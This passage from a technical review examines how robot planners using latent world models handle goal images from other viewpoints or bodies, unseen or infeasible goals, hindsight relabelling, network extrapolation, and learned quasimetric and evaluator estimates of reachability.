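where $\alpha$ is a fixed margin. Two views of the same moment should be closer together than two moments in the same view. The encoder therefore has to rely on what is happening in the scene and not on where the camera stands. The researchers used the resulting distance as a reward, and a real robot learned to pour from video of a person pouring.

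XIRL (Zakka and colleagues, 2021) aligned videos of differently shaped agents doing the same task, so that frames from the same stage of the task had similar embeddings. Its reward increased as the embedding of the current frame got closer to that of the finished task. VIP (Ma and colleagues, 2022) trained an encoder on videos of people so that the distance between the embeddings of a frame and a goal reflected how much of the task remained, and used that distance as a reward for robots. A latent-distance planner could use such embeddings directly.

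RoboJEPA, a more recent system, learned from 12 robot platforms and has a separate input layer for each of 26 action spaces. That helps it predict what each robot's actions do, but its planning cost still compares the whole image, including the arm. For the real trials, Zholus and colleagues recorded the goal images with the same Franka arm used in the trials. Training on many robots is therefore not evidence that the planner can follow a goal image that shows a different robot.

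*DexLatentWorld* (2026), a planner for robot hands, represents the hand and the objects as separate sets of points in space. It gets a target for the hand by fitting a hand model to the goal image. The cost depends on the stage of the task. While reaching, the planner compares the predicted hand with the target hand. While placing an object, it mainly measures how far the predicted object's points are from the goal object, and gives the hand a lower weight.

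This design could work with photographs of human hands, but the published settings don't show that it does. The system finds the hand in the goal image by giving an image-segmentation program three prompts, all of which describe a robot or robotic hand.

*DexLatentWorld* also penalizes predicted movement of the scene while the hand is reaching. This could discourage the hand from knocking over a glass on its way, but the penalty only covers movement that the model predicts within the five-step horizon.

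Some work replaces the single goal image with other kinds of instruction. Demo-JEPA, by He, Li and colleagues (2026), is a method for imitating a demonstration performed by a different body. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026), which cites Demo-JEPA, derives the goal embedding from instructions such as "put the cup on the coaster", which specify neither a camera viewpoint nor a hand.

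An encoder that leaves out the viewpoint or the body can make a goal appear reached before the robot has done anything. If it gives every view of a scene the same embedding, a goal that differs from the present only in viewpoint has a distance of zero. For example, a robot with a camera on its wrist might be given a picture of the back of a box and be expected to move until its camera shows the same view. The planner would score the present view as a perfect match, so no movement could improve the score. With an ordinary encoder, a goal image from another camera or body can never appear fully reached.

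If the encoder ignores the arm completely, a cup on its coaster has the same embedding whether or not the gripper is still holding it, so letting go doesn't lower the planner's cost. A guardrail cost that used this embedding also couldn't detect a gripper pressing against someone's hand. Lower weights, as in DexLatentWorld, are more flexible because an engineer can change them for each task without retraining the encoder.

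### What the robot trials measured

The V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA trials both used goal images from the robot's own setup. They give a baseline for matching goals but don't test goal images from another camera or another body.

Even that baseline is imprecise. Zholus and colleagues ran 30 trials for each combination of model and task, and a person scored each trial. The largest model grasped the object in 67% of trials, kept it lifted in 50%, and completed pick-and-place in 27% (95% confidence interval about 14% to 44%). The 2-billion-parameter version completed pick-and-place in 31%, but there were too few trials to tell whether the largest model is worse at the task. V-JEPA 2-AC had ten trials per task in each lab, so its results are less certain. Trials of this size could reveal a large effect, such as a fall from 80% to 10% when a hand replaces the gripper in the goal image, but would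 probably miss a small one.

In RoboJEPA's real trials, the arm had the same pose in the goal image as at the start, so only the object differed. Zholus and colleagues did the same in a simulated pushing task, and counted a trial as a success if the object moved towards its target. Even with no mismatch in the goal image, no model succeeded until its training had used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. A human hand in the goal image would add a difference that may be larger than the one made by the object.

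Neither team's results tables list collisions, contact forces or damaged objects, and a trial can score well despite them. In RoboJEPA's pick-and-place trials, an attempt counted as a success if the object ended up in the right place, however many times the robot had dropped it. With the smaller models, the gripper often opened by accident and dropped the object. In another simulated task, the arm had to reach around a coffee machine, and the score depended only on how close the gripper came to its target. An arm that scraped along the machine on its way to the target would score as well as one that kept clear of it.

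The paper is also unclear about how far the real arm could move in one step. One appendix gives a limit of 5 cm, while the table of settings gives 0.15, presumably in metres.

Counting accidents in future trials would take little extra effort, but 30 trials are too few to establish safety. If a robot broke nothing in 30 trials, its true breakage rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a breakage, all with the kind of goal image that users would supply.

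## Studies of goals never seen in training

A goal image can mislead a robot if nothing like the goal appeared in the training data, even when the image comes from the robot's own camera, shows its own arm and depicts something it could do. The encoder may map such a goal to the embedding of a different scene. The predictor may never forecast a state near the goal, so no plan seems to reach it. A learned policy or value function, if the robot uses one, has to extrapolate from its training goals and may do so incorrectly.

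### A goal state missing from the data

In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) found a clear example of a misplaced goal in a gridworld, a simulated grid of 13 × 13 cells divided into four rooms. They collected 200,000 steps of training data in episodes that ended as soon as the agent touched the goal, so no recorded step could start with the agent on the goal.

Li and colleagues then decoded the agent's position from the trained encoder's output. The error was 10.5 cells, most of the width of the grid, when the agent was on the goal, and about 0.005 cells when it was anywhere else. Planning success was 0.00. When they let the data-collecting agent walk through the goal, success rose to 1.00 in every training run of both versions of the model.

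The usual measurements did not reveal the problem because none of them covered the missing state. One-step predictions, longer rollouts and decoded positions had all been perfect on ordinary states, and they stayed the same after the repair. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) cites a more general finding that a latent world model's accuracy on the states the planner reaches predicts planning success, while its accuracy on its training data does not.

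The last frame of each episode probably entered training as a prediction target. But the method computes targets with a separate, slowly updated copy of the encoder, so the encoder never learned from that frame directly. An image in the dataset may therefore still be new to the encoder.

The gridworld case is indirect evidence about latent-distance planners because its planner scored plans by decoded position instead of embedding distance. The decoder was probably not trained on the on-goal state either, so part of the 10.5-cell error could come from the decoder rather than the encoder.

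Even if the encoder misplaces a goal in embedding space, the goal's distance from itself is zero, so the cost would be zero if the agent arrived. But states next to the goal may be no closer to it in embedding space than states on the other side of the building. Suppose the encoder gave the image at the goal almost the same embedding as a cell in the opposite corner. The planner would send the agent to that corner, and both the predicted cost and the cost measured on arrival would be near zero. Comparing the two costs, which exposes adversarial plans, would miss this failure.

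### Telling an encoder error from a predictor error

An unfamiliar goal can also have a sensible embedding, but the predictor never outputs a state close to it. Every plan is then predicted to end far from the goal, as it might be if the goal were impossible. A robot that gave up when the predicted distance exceeded some threshold would refuse a task it could do.

If someone can steer the robot to the goal once, the recording helps to distinguish prediction errors from encoding errors. An engineer can feed the recorded actions to the predictor and compare its final forecast with the goal's embedding. If the real frames approach the goal in embedding space but the forecasts don't, the predictor is at fault. If the real frames don't approach the goal until the last one, the fault lies with the encoder or the distance measure. The distance can also fail to guide the planner toward familiar goals,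 as happened in the mazes.

A failed run alone doesn't show that the goal was unfamiliar. Li and colleagues also tested planning with a simulated jointed arm, where the training data did cover the goals, and their planner did worse than random actions. The arm ended within 0.2 units of its target in 3% of episodes, compared with 23% for random actions, and within 0.3 units in 10%, compared with 57%. It first moved toward the target, coming within about 0.15 units at its closest, then drifted 1 to 5 units away. Li and colleagues suspect that inaccurate forecasts caused the failures.

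### Hindsight relabelling

A goal-conditioned policy takes a state and a goal and returns an action, without searching. Engineers often train such policies with hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. If a robot tries to push a box to the left edge of a table but leaves it in the middle, the method changes the recorded goal to the middle, so that the failed attempt serves as an example of how to push a box there.

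Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, describe the procedure for a fixed set of recordings. For a recorded state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, it picks the same or a later state $s_i$ from the same recording and uses $g' = \phi(s_i)$ as the new goal, where $\phi$ extracts whatever counts for the task, such as the box's position. It then recomputes the reward, which is 1 if the state is close enough to $g'$ and 0 otherwise. An imitation method trains the policy $\pi$ to maximize

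$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(s,a,g')\,\log \pi(a \mid s, g')\,\big]$$

where the weight $w$ can favour actions that led to the goal efficiently.

Relabelling turns failed attempts into useful training data, but only for goals the robot has already reached. In every relabelled example, the recorded actions led from the state to the goal. A policy or value function trained only on these examples therefore gets no training on unreachable goals.

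### Experiments with unseen goals

Yang and colleagues tested how well these methods generalize to goals outside the recordings. The first task was to move a point on a plane. Most training goals lay on the upper half of a circle with a radius of 10, and the test goals lay all around circles with radii of 10 and 20. Plain imitation generalized well from clean expert recordings, but with noisy recordings it copied the noise and failed. A method that learned values without penalizing unfamiliar actions overestimated them and followed odd paths. A "pessimistic" method, which lowers the value of unfamiliar actions, stayed in the upper half even when the goal was in the lower half.

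Yang and colleagues then built a benchmark with a simulated robot arm and hand. It has nine tasks like those in the training data and 17 unfamiliar ones, though in four of the 17 only the object's starting position was unfamiliar. The table gives average success rates. Its results for GOAT, the method they propose, are for the better version.

| Method | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
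| GOAT (weighted imitation with several value functions) | 91.2% | 70.9% |
| WGCSL (weighted imitation) | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| CQL (pessimistic values) | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| GCSL (imitation with relabelling) | 62.3% | 28.8% |
| Plain imitation | 59.5% | 21.7% |
| DDPG (values without pessimism) | 44.6% | 23.7% |

Success rates fell much more on some tasks than on average. After training on low targets, plain imitation lifted an object to a low target in 72% of trials and to a high one in 3%. The best method for sliding an object to a distant target succeeded in only 29% of trials.

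The point on a plane may have been an unusually favourable case. The best policy for it is to move straight towards the goal, up to a maximum step, which is a piecewise linear function. According to *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), networks of ReLU units, whose output is also piecewise linear, can extrapolate such a function correctly if the training data show all its corners. The mapping from camera images to arm movements is unlikely to be that simple.

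Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on how much reward a policy loses compared with an expert:

$$\text{loss} \;\leq\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big[\,\text{imitation error} + \text{expert error} + d_1 + \text{sampling error}\,\big]$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\gamma$ is the discount rate, and $d_1$ measures how much the test situations differ from the training situations. If no test goal occurs in training, $d_1$ takes its maximum value of 2, and the bound is at least $4R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. With rewards of 0 or 1, no policy can lose more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so for entirely new goals the bound excludes no possible loss. For an infeasible goal, the expert also earns no reward, so the loss is zero whatever the robot does, even if it causes damage.

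More recent work has mostly tested new combinations of familiar parts. The benchmark *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) has 8 types of environment and 85 datasets. One of its main challenges is "stitching", or joining pieces of different recordings into a route that no single recording contains. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), each environment has five evaluation goals. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026), the training goals are ones that an individual data-collecting policy could reach, and the harder test requires combining the behaviour of several policies.

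*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies start-goal pairs that are farther apart than any in training. It proves that a policy based on a quasimetric can choose the same action for a distant goal as it would for a waypoint on the best route there. Success on nearby pairs can then carry over to distant ones. The argument doesn't cover infeasible goals, because no route leads to them.

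A goal can also be new without being very different from the training goals. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that trains on goals on the black squares of a chessboard. A goal on a white square is new, but the agent can reach it by interpolating between the neighbouring black squares. The paper's test is harder, with training goals near the centre of the map and test goals near the edge. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restricts training goals to one quarter of the workspace. Both methods it compares performed worse on goals from the whole workspace, but performance fell less for the one with rotational symmetry built into its network. The built-in symmetry supplied knowledge the method was otherwise missing, that a task stays the same when everything is rotated.

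All of these tests use goals that are meant to be reachable, and they score the agent on whether it reaches them. A policy that stops and one that sweeps everything off the table both count as failures. The experiments therefore give a good idea of how often unfamiliar goals cause failure, but little information about how harmful the failures are.

### What networks output far from their training data

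Work on extrapolation in general gives some idea of what a policy might do instead. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs often drifted towards a constant. That constant was close to the best prediction a network could make if it ignored its input:

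$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here the $y_i$ are the correct training outputs and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. With squared error loss, the constant is the average training output. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data.

The pattern appeared across eight datasets, including photographs, skin images and product reviews, and with several kinds of network. Kang and colleagues attribute it to the later layers of a network, which respond mainly to features that occur in training. An unfamiliar input activates these features less, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds, and in a trained network these add up to roughly the best constant prediction.

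Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool a classifier, its output moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but gave higher ages when they were speckled with noise, perhaps because the speckles resemble wrinkles. Kang and colleagues left imitation learning and Q-learning, a common way to train value functions, for future work. A policy with an unfamiliar goal may also not drift towards the constant in the same way, because it still receives an ordinary camera frame and only part of its input is unfamiliar.

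Later work shows that the drift depends on the type of network. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that for some training data, the expected output of an infinitely wide standard network grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. Adding a single layer norm to such a network, an operation that rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard size, keeps the expected output bounded. Small real networks behaved the same way in their experiments. The guarantee depends on how the network was trained, since other weights can fit the data equally well without any bound on the output.

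Rocha and colleagues measured the unbounded kind of failure in a small network without such normalization. They trained it to compute $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3. At $x = 200$ it returned about 1,100 instead of the correct 40,000. They regard this growth and the drift towards a constant as the same failure, because in both cases the network fails to apply the rule behind the data. They add that the constant is in some respect more dangerous, because a plausible mid-range value arouses less suspicion.

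An encoder with bounded output can also be badly wrong. The gridworld encoder that Li and colleagues used ends in a layer norm, which bounds its output, but the decoded position was still 10.5 cells off.

### Whether the default is cautious or just average

The best constant prediction can be a cautious one, as Kang and colleagues showed with an image classifier that was allowed to abstain. A correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong one scored -4, and abstaining scored 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class scores an average of $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ points, so the best constant choice is to abstain. A network trained to predict the points for each choice abstained more often as images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because its training data always had a class as the correct answer.

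The same calculation shows what hindsight relabelling might do to a robot's default. Suppose that acting earns 1 point if it succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, and that holding still earns 0. If a share $p$ of the attempts in the training data succeeded, acting earns on average

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

A network that reverted to these averages would hold still if $p$ were below 0.8. Relabelling turns every attempt into a success, so $p$ becomes 1 and the network would act by default. The example is simplified, and nobody seems to have tested it on a robot, but it suggests that a designer who wants a cautious default should keep some failures in the data and give the robot the option of holding still.

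For a policy that imitates recorded movements with a squared error, the constant is the average movement. If the recordings contain as many movements to the left as to the right, these cancel out and the arm hardly moves, so it would stall harmlessly. If most of the recordings show the arm reaching forward, the default is a push forward. In either case, if the gripper is open in half of the recordings and closed in the other half, the average is half open, which could be enough to drop a mug. A policy that outputs probabilities instead of a single action would choose among the recorded actions at random, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. None of these defaults depends on what is on the table.

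A value function could also return the average distance to the goals in its training data. If those goals were typically 12 steps away, it might estimate about 12 steps for a goal that the robot can never reach.

### A policy's familiar actions and a planner's search

A policy computes an action in a single pass, without searching for a better one, so an unfamiliar goal is likely to produce an action much like those in the recordings, even if that action is wrong. A planner's search is more like the way Kang and colleagues altered the digits, where the network's output moved away from the constant. So even if the planner's networks would revert to an average on random unfamiliar inputs, the search may find inputs for which they don't.

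*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a limited search for high-value actions with a freer one. In the limited search, the agent samples several actions from a policy and executes the one with the highest value under a learned value function. In the freer search, the agent uses the value function's gradients to push actions towards higher values. One version of the freer search found actions with higher estimated values than sampling did, but the agent performed poorly. Its actions were also the least like those in the dataset, and the value function apparently overestimated them because it was trained without data on such actions.

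A policy's typical mistake may be to carry out the wrong task well. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this goal misgeneralisation and examines it in agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. If the goal image shows a mug on a shelf that the arm can't reach, and the recordings only show people putting mugs on the counter, a policy might put the mug on the counter. A planner is more likely to copy the arm's pose from the goal image, or to throw the mug if that scores better. Putting the mug on the counter seems the safest of these outcomes, unless something fragile is there that wasn't in the recordings.

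Pessimistic training could keep a robot close to its training data. This was a fault in the experiment with the point on a plane, where the agent stayed in the upper half although it could have reached the goals below, but it would be an advantage when a goal is infeasible. The effect isn't dependable, however. The pessimistic method succeeded in almost half of the trials on the unfamiliar arm and hand tasks, so it must often have gone beyond its training data.

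## Tests of learned estimates of whether a goal can be reached

A planner could decline an impossible goal if it had a reliable estimate of how many steps away the goal is. Researchers have trained networks to make such estimates, mainly to guide agents towards goals they can reach. The same networks could help detect infeasible goals, but only if they can distinguish a distant goal from an unreachable one.

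### Temporal distance depends on direction

The temporal distance from one state to another is usually defined as the expected number of steps between them. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* that this number depends on the policy. A person who recorded a task slowly may have taken 80 steps, while the best policy needs 20. The optimal temporal distance is the distance under the best policy. If actions have no random effects, it is infinite exactly when no sequence of actions leads to the goal.

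Optimal temporal distance is a quasimetric, which means that it satisfies

$$d(s,s) = 0, \qquad d(s,g) \ge 0, \qquad d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

The last property, the triangle inequality, holds because the route through a waypoint $w$ is one of the available routes, so the best route can't take longer. Unlike an ordinary distance, a quasimetric can differ by direction. For example, a robot can break an egg in one step but can't make it whole again in any number of steps. L1 and L2 distances between embeddings can't express this because they are the same in both directions.

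Unlike embedding distance, temporal distance also gives some protection against damage. If a reachable goal shows an intact mug, breaking the mug on the way makes the remaining distance infinite. A planner with exact temporal distances would therefore avoid any plan it predicted would break the mug. This protection disappears if the goal is infeasible from the start, because the distance is then infinite under every plan.

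### Learning distances from single steps

Wang, Torralba and colleagues introduced quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) in 2023 to learn these distances from recordings. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, describe the method, which works as follows:

1. Choose a network whose structure guarantees that its output $d_\theta$ is a quasimetric, whatever its weights.
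2. For every recorded step from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$, hold the distance $d_\theta(s,s')$ to at most 1.
3. Sample other pairs of states and goals, and push their distances as high as the limits in step 2 allow.

Written as an optimization problem, this is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\big[d_\theta(s,g)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad d_\theta(s,s') \le 1 \;\text{ for every recorded step}$$

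The triangle inequality limits the distance between states that no single recording connects. Suppose one recording shows the arm opening a drawer in three steps, and another starts with the drawer open and shows the arm moving a spoon from it to the table in five. The distance from the closed drawer to the spoon on the table is then at most eight steps. Because training pushes distances up, this distance should settle at the length of the shortest route that the recorded steps form. With enough recordings and no randomness, that length is the optimal temporal distance.

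No chain of recorded steps leads from a broken egg to a whole one, so nothing limits the estimated distance from the first to the second, and training should push it up without bound. A feasibility test needs this behavior, but the description assumes an ideal version of the method. A real network outputs finite numbers and tends to give similar inputs similar distances. If the encoder gives a whole egg and a cracked one nearly the same embedding, the estimated distance may stay small. Yamada and colleagues' successor to QRL also replaces the strict limits with penalties and transforms the distances before maximizing them. An engineer would therefore still have to decide how large an estimate must be for a goal to count as impossible.

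Missing recordings have the same effect as physical impossibility. If nobody recorded the drawer being opened, the distance to the spoon has no limit, and the robot would reject a task it could do. Randomness can instead make an unlikely outcome appear close. If a thrown ball lands in a cup once in a thousand recorded throws, the limit of 1 still applies to that step, so the ball in the cup appears to be one step away. Myers and colleagues note that earlier quasimetric methods fail in environments with randomness, or when the recorded behaviour is poor.

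### Later quasimetric methods

Myers and colleagues address both problems. Their method first estimates how likely each state is to occur later in a recording, and then adjusts the resulting distances until they obey the triangle inequality and agree with the environment's dynamics. If $Q^*_g(s,a)$ is the best discounted chance of reaching goal $g$ after action $a$, and $V^*_g(g)$ is the value of already being there, the exact distance is

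$$d((s,a),g) = \log V^*_g(g) - \log Q^*_g(s,a)$$

For an unreachable goal, $Q^*_g$ is zero and the distance is infinite. The method provably converges to this distance if the recordings cover every state and action, but robot recordings from real kitchens always fall far short of that coverage.

In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) train on waypoints several steps ahead as well as on the next state. They report better results than earlier methods on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps, and also used the method for manipulation with a real robot. Long range matters for feasibility because an estimate that stops growing after a few hundred steps can't separate remote goals from impossible ones.

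Yamada and colleagues deal with movements that no single action can produce. Their example is a simplified car that can turn and drive forwards or backwards but can't slide sideways. If it turns by a small amount $\Delta$, drives forward by $\Delta$, turns back and reverses by $\Delta$, it returns to its original heading and forward position but has moved sideways by $\Delta^2$. With $\Delta = 0.1$, it moves sideways by 0.01 each time, so a hundred repetitions move it by 1. A feasibility test that considered only single movements would wrongly classify a parking space beside the car as unreachable. Their method estimates which movements the agent can make over a short period and limits how quickly the learned distance may change along those movements. It mostly outperformed QRL on OGBench.

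Success rates like these show that agents can use the distances to get to reachable goals, but they don't measure the distances assigned to impossible goals. An agent can rank routes well and still estimate that a goal it can never reach is 40 steps away.

### Costs learned for latent-distance planners

Several groups have added a learned estimate of progress to a frozen world model. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, first analysed why LeWM's own distance gives so little guidance. For pairs of frames $k$ steps apart in the same recording, the average squared distance between embeddings is

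$$D(k) = B(k) - 2q(k)$$

where $B$ depends on the average and spread of the earlier and later frames separately, and $q$ measures how strongly the two embeddings vary together. In two simulated navigation tasks, $B$ hardly changed with $k$, and the changes in $q$ became smaller as the frames moved further apart. The distance therefore levelled off. An impossible goal that looks like an ordinary frame would probably get about the same distance as a remote but reachable one.

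A small network then learned to estimate the distance between frames from groups of three, each made up of a starting frame and two later frames from the same recording. Training penalizes the network unless it places the earlier of the two later frames closer to the starting frame by at least a fixed margin. Using this learned distance as the planning cost raised LeWM's average success over four tasks from 32.7% to 63.0%. Hierarchical planners with two to four levels averaged between 49.8% and 61.7%.

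The new distance estimate is useful for planning but unsuitable for testing whether a goal can be reached. The frames compared in training always come from the same recording, so the network never has to assign a distance to a pair that no route connects. It learns only which frame is nearer, so its output isn't a number of steps. The estimate is also the same in both directions. If a recording shows an egg being broken, training makes the whole egg and the broken egg close to each other. A planner asked to restore the egg would therefore get a short distance to an impossible goal.

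A directed cost avoids the last of these problems. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) describes one called Temporal-Distance-JEPA, which learns from the number of steps between an earlier and a later frame of a demonstration. The paper contrasts it with methods that estimate a value function. But if every training pair runs forward in time, the network has no examples of goals that can't be reached. It has to extrapolate from whole-to-broken pairs to broken-to-whole ones, and the training data doesn't determine the answer.

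*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* uses failed attempts as well as successful ones in training. Its planner attempts goals from nearby starting points and then from farther ones, and a small network learns to give later frames of successful attempts a lower cost. For a failed attempt, the method ranks frames by how close they are to successful routes to the same goal. On 50 test cases each, success rose from 54% to 98% in a two-room environment and from 82% to 96% in a maze. The method treats failures as examples of partial progress, not as evidence that a goal is unreachable. An impossible goal would have no successful route to compare with, and 5,721 of the 6,121 attempts in the two-room environment succeeded.

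In *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation*, Chahe, Cai and Zhou (2026) train a cost function on altered versions of recorded routes, so that larger deviations from the route get a higher cost. This training also requires a route that reached the goal.

### Why discounted values hide impossible goals

Many agents estimate a discounted value instead of a distance. If reaching the goal ends the episode and takes $\tau$ steps, the value is

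$$V(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate and $\gamma^\tau$ counts as zero if the agent never arrives. The table shows the value for a discount rate of 0.99, and the same value as a distance, $-\ln V$.

| Steps to the goal | Value | $-\ln V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.886 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 1.01 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 3.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10.05 |
| never | 0 | infinite |

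If a network's typical error is 0.05, its values can't distinguish a goal 300 steps away from an impossible one. Even an error of 0.0001 would hide the difference at 1,000 steps. When an agent always needs 12 steps, an error of 0.01 in the value changes the estimated distance by about one step. But if the network gives an impossible goal a value of 0.01 instead of 0, that value converts to 458 steps, which looks like a long but feasible task.

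A discount rate of 0.999 would raise the value at 1,000 steps to 0.37, but each extra step would then change the value by only 0.1%, making it harder to rank plans that differ by a step or two. The value also mixes time with probability. At a discount rate of 0.99, a goal that the agent is certain to reach in 300 steps has about the same value as one that it has a 5% chance of reaching in a single step and otherwise never reaches. A robot can't distinguish these cases from the value alone, although the difference matters when it is deciding whether to try.

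Training a network to output the distance directly avoids squeezing remote goals into a narrow range near zero, which is one argument for the quasimetric methods. But it doesn't settle what the network outputs for pairs that its training data don't connect.

### SUN's theorem about unreachable goals

Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, use such values to choose what an agent should explore next. Their score for a possible goal multiplies its value by its novelty:

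$$\text{SUN}(g \mid s) = V(s,g)\cdot\frac{1}{n_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of times the agent has visited $g$. One of their examples has two closed rooms, and the agent starts each episode in one of them at random. It has seen little of the second room because it rarely starts there. An agent that follows novelty alone would pick a goal in the second room even when it has started in the first and can't get out.

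If the values are exact, an unreachable goal provably scores zero, however novel it is. The score is the goal's value multiplied by its novelty, and the value is zero when no policy available to the agent can reach the goal. With learned values, novelty can magnify a small error. Suppose a reachable goal has a value of 0.9 and the agent has visited it 1,000 times, so its score is 0.9/1,000, or 0.0009. An unreachable goal with one earlier visit and a mistaken value of 0.01 scores 0.01, about eleven times as much.

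In two gridworlds where the researchers knew which goals were reachable, the agent chose unreachable goals about eight times less often than when it chose goals by novelty alone. It made most of these mistakes early in training. Agents using two earlier methods, which measure disagreement among several value networks, chose unreachable goals more often than agents using any version of SUN. Disagreement falls only after every network has learned from repeated failures that the goal is unreachable, and those failures would be expensive on a physical robot.

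Another of their results shows what a value can certify. If the agent reaches the goal within $n$ steps, it contributes at most 1 to the value, and otherwise at most $\gamma^{n+1}$. It follows that

$$\Pr(\tau \le n) \;\ge\; V(s,g) - \gamma^{\,n+1}$$

A high exact value can show that a goal is reachable. With a discount rate of 0.99, for example, a value of 0.5 means the agent has at least a 37% chance of arriving within 200 steps. For a value of 0.049, the same bound is negative and so guarantees nothing, but the goal may still be reachable.

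SUN's agent also drops a goal when the estimated value falls below what it was when the agent selected the goal. If actions have no random effects and the value is exact, the value never falls while the agent is on its way to the goal. Unlike a rule based on embedding distance, this rule tolerates detours, because the true value keeps rising while the agent walks round a wall. It wouldn't reliably catch a stalled agent, because the estimated value doesn't fall if the agent stays where it is and the network doesn't change.

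### An evaluator trained on infeasible targets

*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, ICML 2025) addresses infeasibility most directly. Zhao and colleagues studied agents with a generator, a network that proposes subgoals or imagines next states. Generators sometimes propose states that the agent can't reach, and a planner that accepts them makes plans the agent can't carry out. The researchers trained a separate network, the evaluator, to reject such targets.

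They distinguish two kinds of infeasible target. A permanently infeasible target, such as a picture of a gridworld with no agent in it, doesn't belong to the environment. The floating mug is also of this kind. A temporarily infeasible target is a real state that the agent can't reach from its current one. The whole egg falls into this second category once the egg is broken, even though it can never be made whole again.

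The main test environment, SwordShieldMonster, is a gridworld in which an agent must avoid lava, collect a sword and a shield, and then defeat a monster. The agent can't put either item down, so once it has the sword, it can't reach any state without the sword for the rest of the episode, including one where it holds only the shield. In a second environment, RandDistShift, the agent only has to find a route past the lava, so there are no temporarily infeasible targets.

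#### Why reached goals aren't enough

As with policies, hindsight relabelling with later states from the same episode gives an evaluator only feasible examples. Using earlier states as well adds a few infeasible ones, such as a state from before the agent picked up the sword. But an episode in which the agent picked up the sword first never includes a state where it holds only the shield, and no episode includes an image without an agent. Zhao and colleagues argue that scaling up training alone can't fill these gaps.

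They therefore take half of the training targets from states in the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator's own proposals, including its impossible ones. The other episodes supply the shield-only state as a target for an agent that has the sword.

#### How the evaluator learns without labels

Nobody has to mark these targets as feasible or infeasible. The evaluator estimates $D(s,g)$, the number of steps that the agent's policy needs to get from $s$ to the target $g$. After each step from $s$ to $s'$, it updates the estimate:

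$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

The update sets $D(s',g)$, the estimated number of steps from $s'$ to the target $g$, to zero if $s'$ matches the target and to infinity if the episode ends at $s'$ without a match. For a feasible target, the zeros propagate back to earlier states and the estimates settle at the true number of steps. An infeasible target never produces a zero, so the estimate keeps growing by a step with every update.

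The evaluator outputs a histogram instead of a single number. Each bar gives the probability that the agent will need exactly that many steps, and adding up the first $\tau$ bars gives the probability of arriving in time:

$$\Pr(D \le \tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\Pr(D = t)$$

This separates the time of arrival from its probability, whereas a discounted value combines them. If the agent is sure to arrive in ten steps, all the probability is in the tenth bar. If it has a 5% chance of arriving in one step, the first bar holds 0.05. However, the experiments used only 16 bars, and the last covers everything from 16 steps upwards, including targets that are never reached. A target 20 steps away and an impossible one are therefore both counted in that bar, so the evaluator can estimate whether the agent will arrive within 15 steps, but not whether it will ever arrive.

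#### Results

Zhao and colleagues ran eight sets of experiments, with 20 training runs for each result. They trained the agents that plan with subgoals on 50 layouts and tested them on new ones. In SwordShieldMonster, about 3% of the generator's proposals were permanently infeasible and about 5% were temporarily infeasible.

These rates are low, but planning can increase their effect. LEAP, one of the agents, uses CEM to find a chain of up to three subgoals leading to the final goal. At an 8% rate of infeasible proposals, 22% of randomly drawn three-subgoal chains would contain at least one infeasible subgoal ($1 - 0.92^3$). But CEM may favour chains that pass through impossible states because they can look like shortcuts, just as it favours plans whose cost the world model underestimates.

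With the evaluator, LEAP and Skipper, another subgoal planner, chose infeasible targets significantly less often and performed better on new layouts. The evaluator also improved Dyna, an agent that learns from imagined steps. Zhao and colleagues measured the evaluator's accuracy mainly by the average error in its estimated number of steps. That doesn't measure what share of infeasible targets it would catch at a given threshold, or how many feasible ones it would reject.

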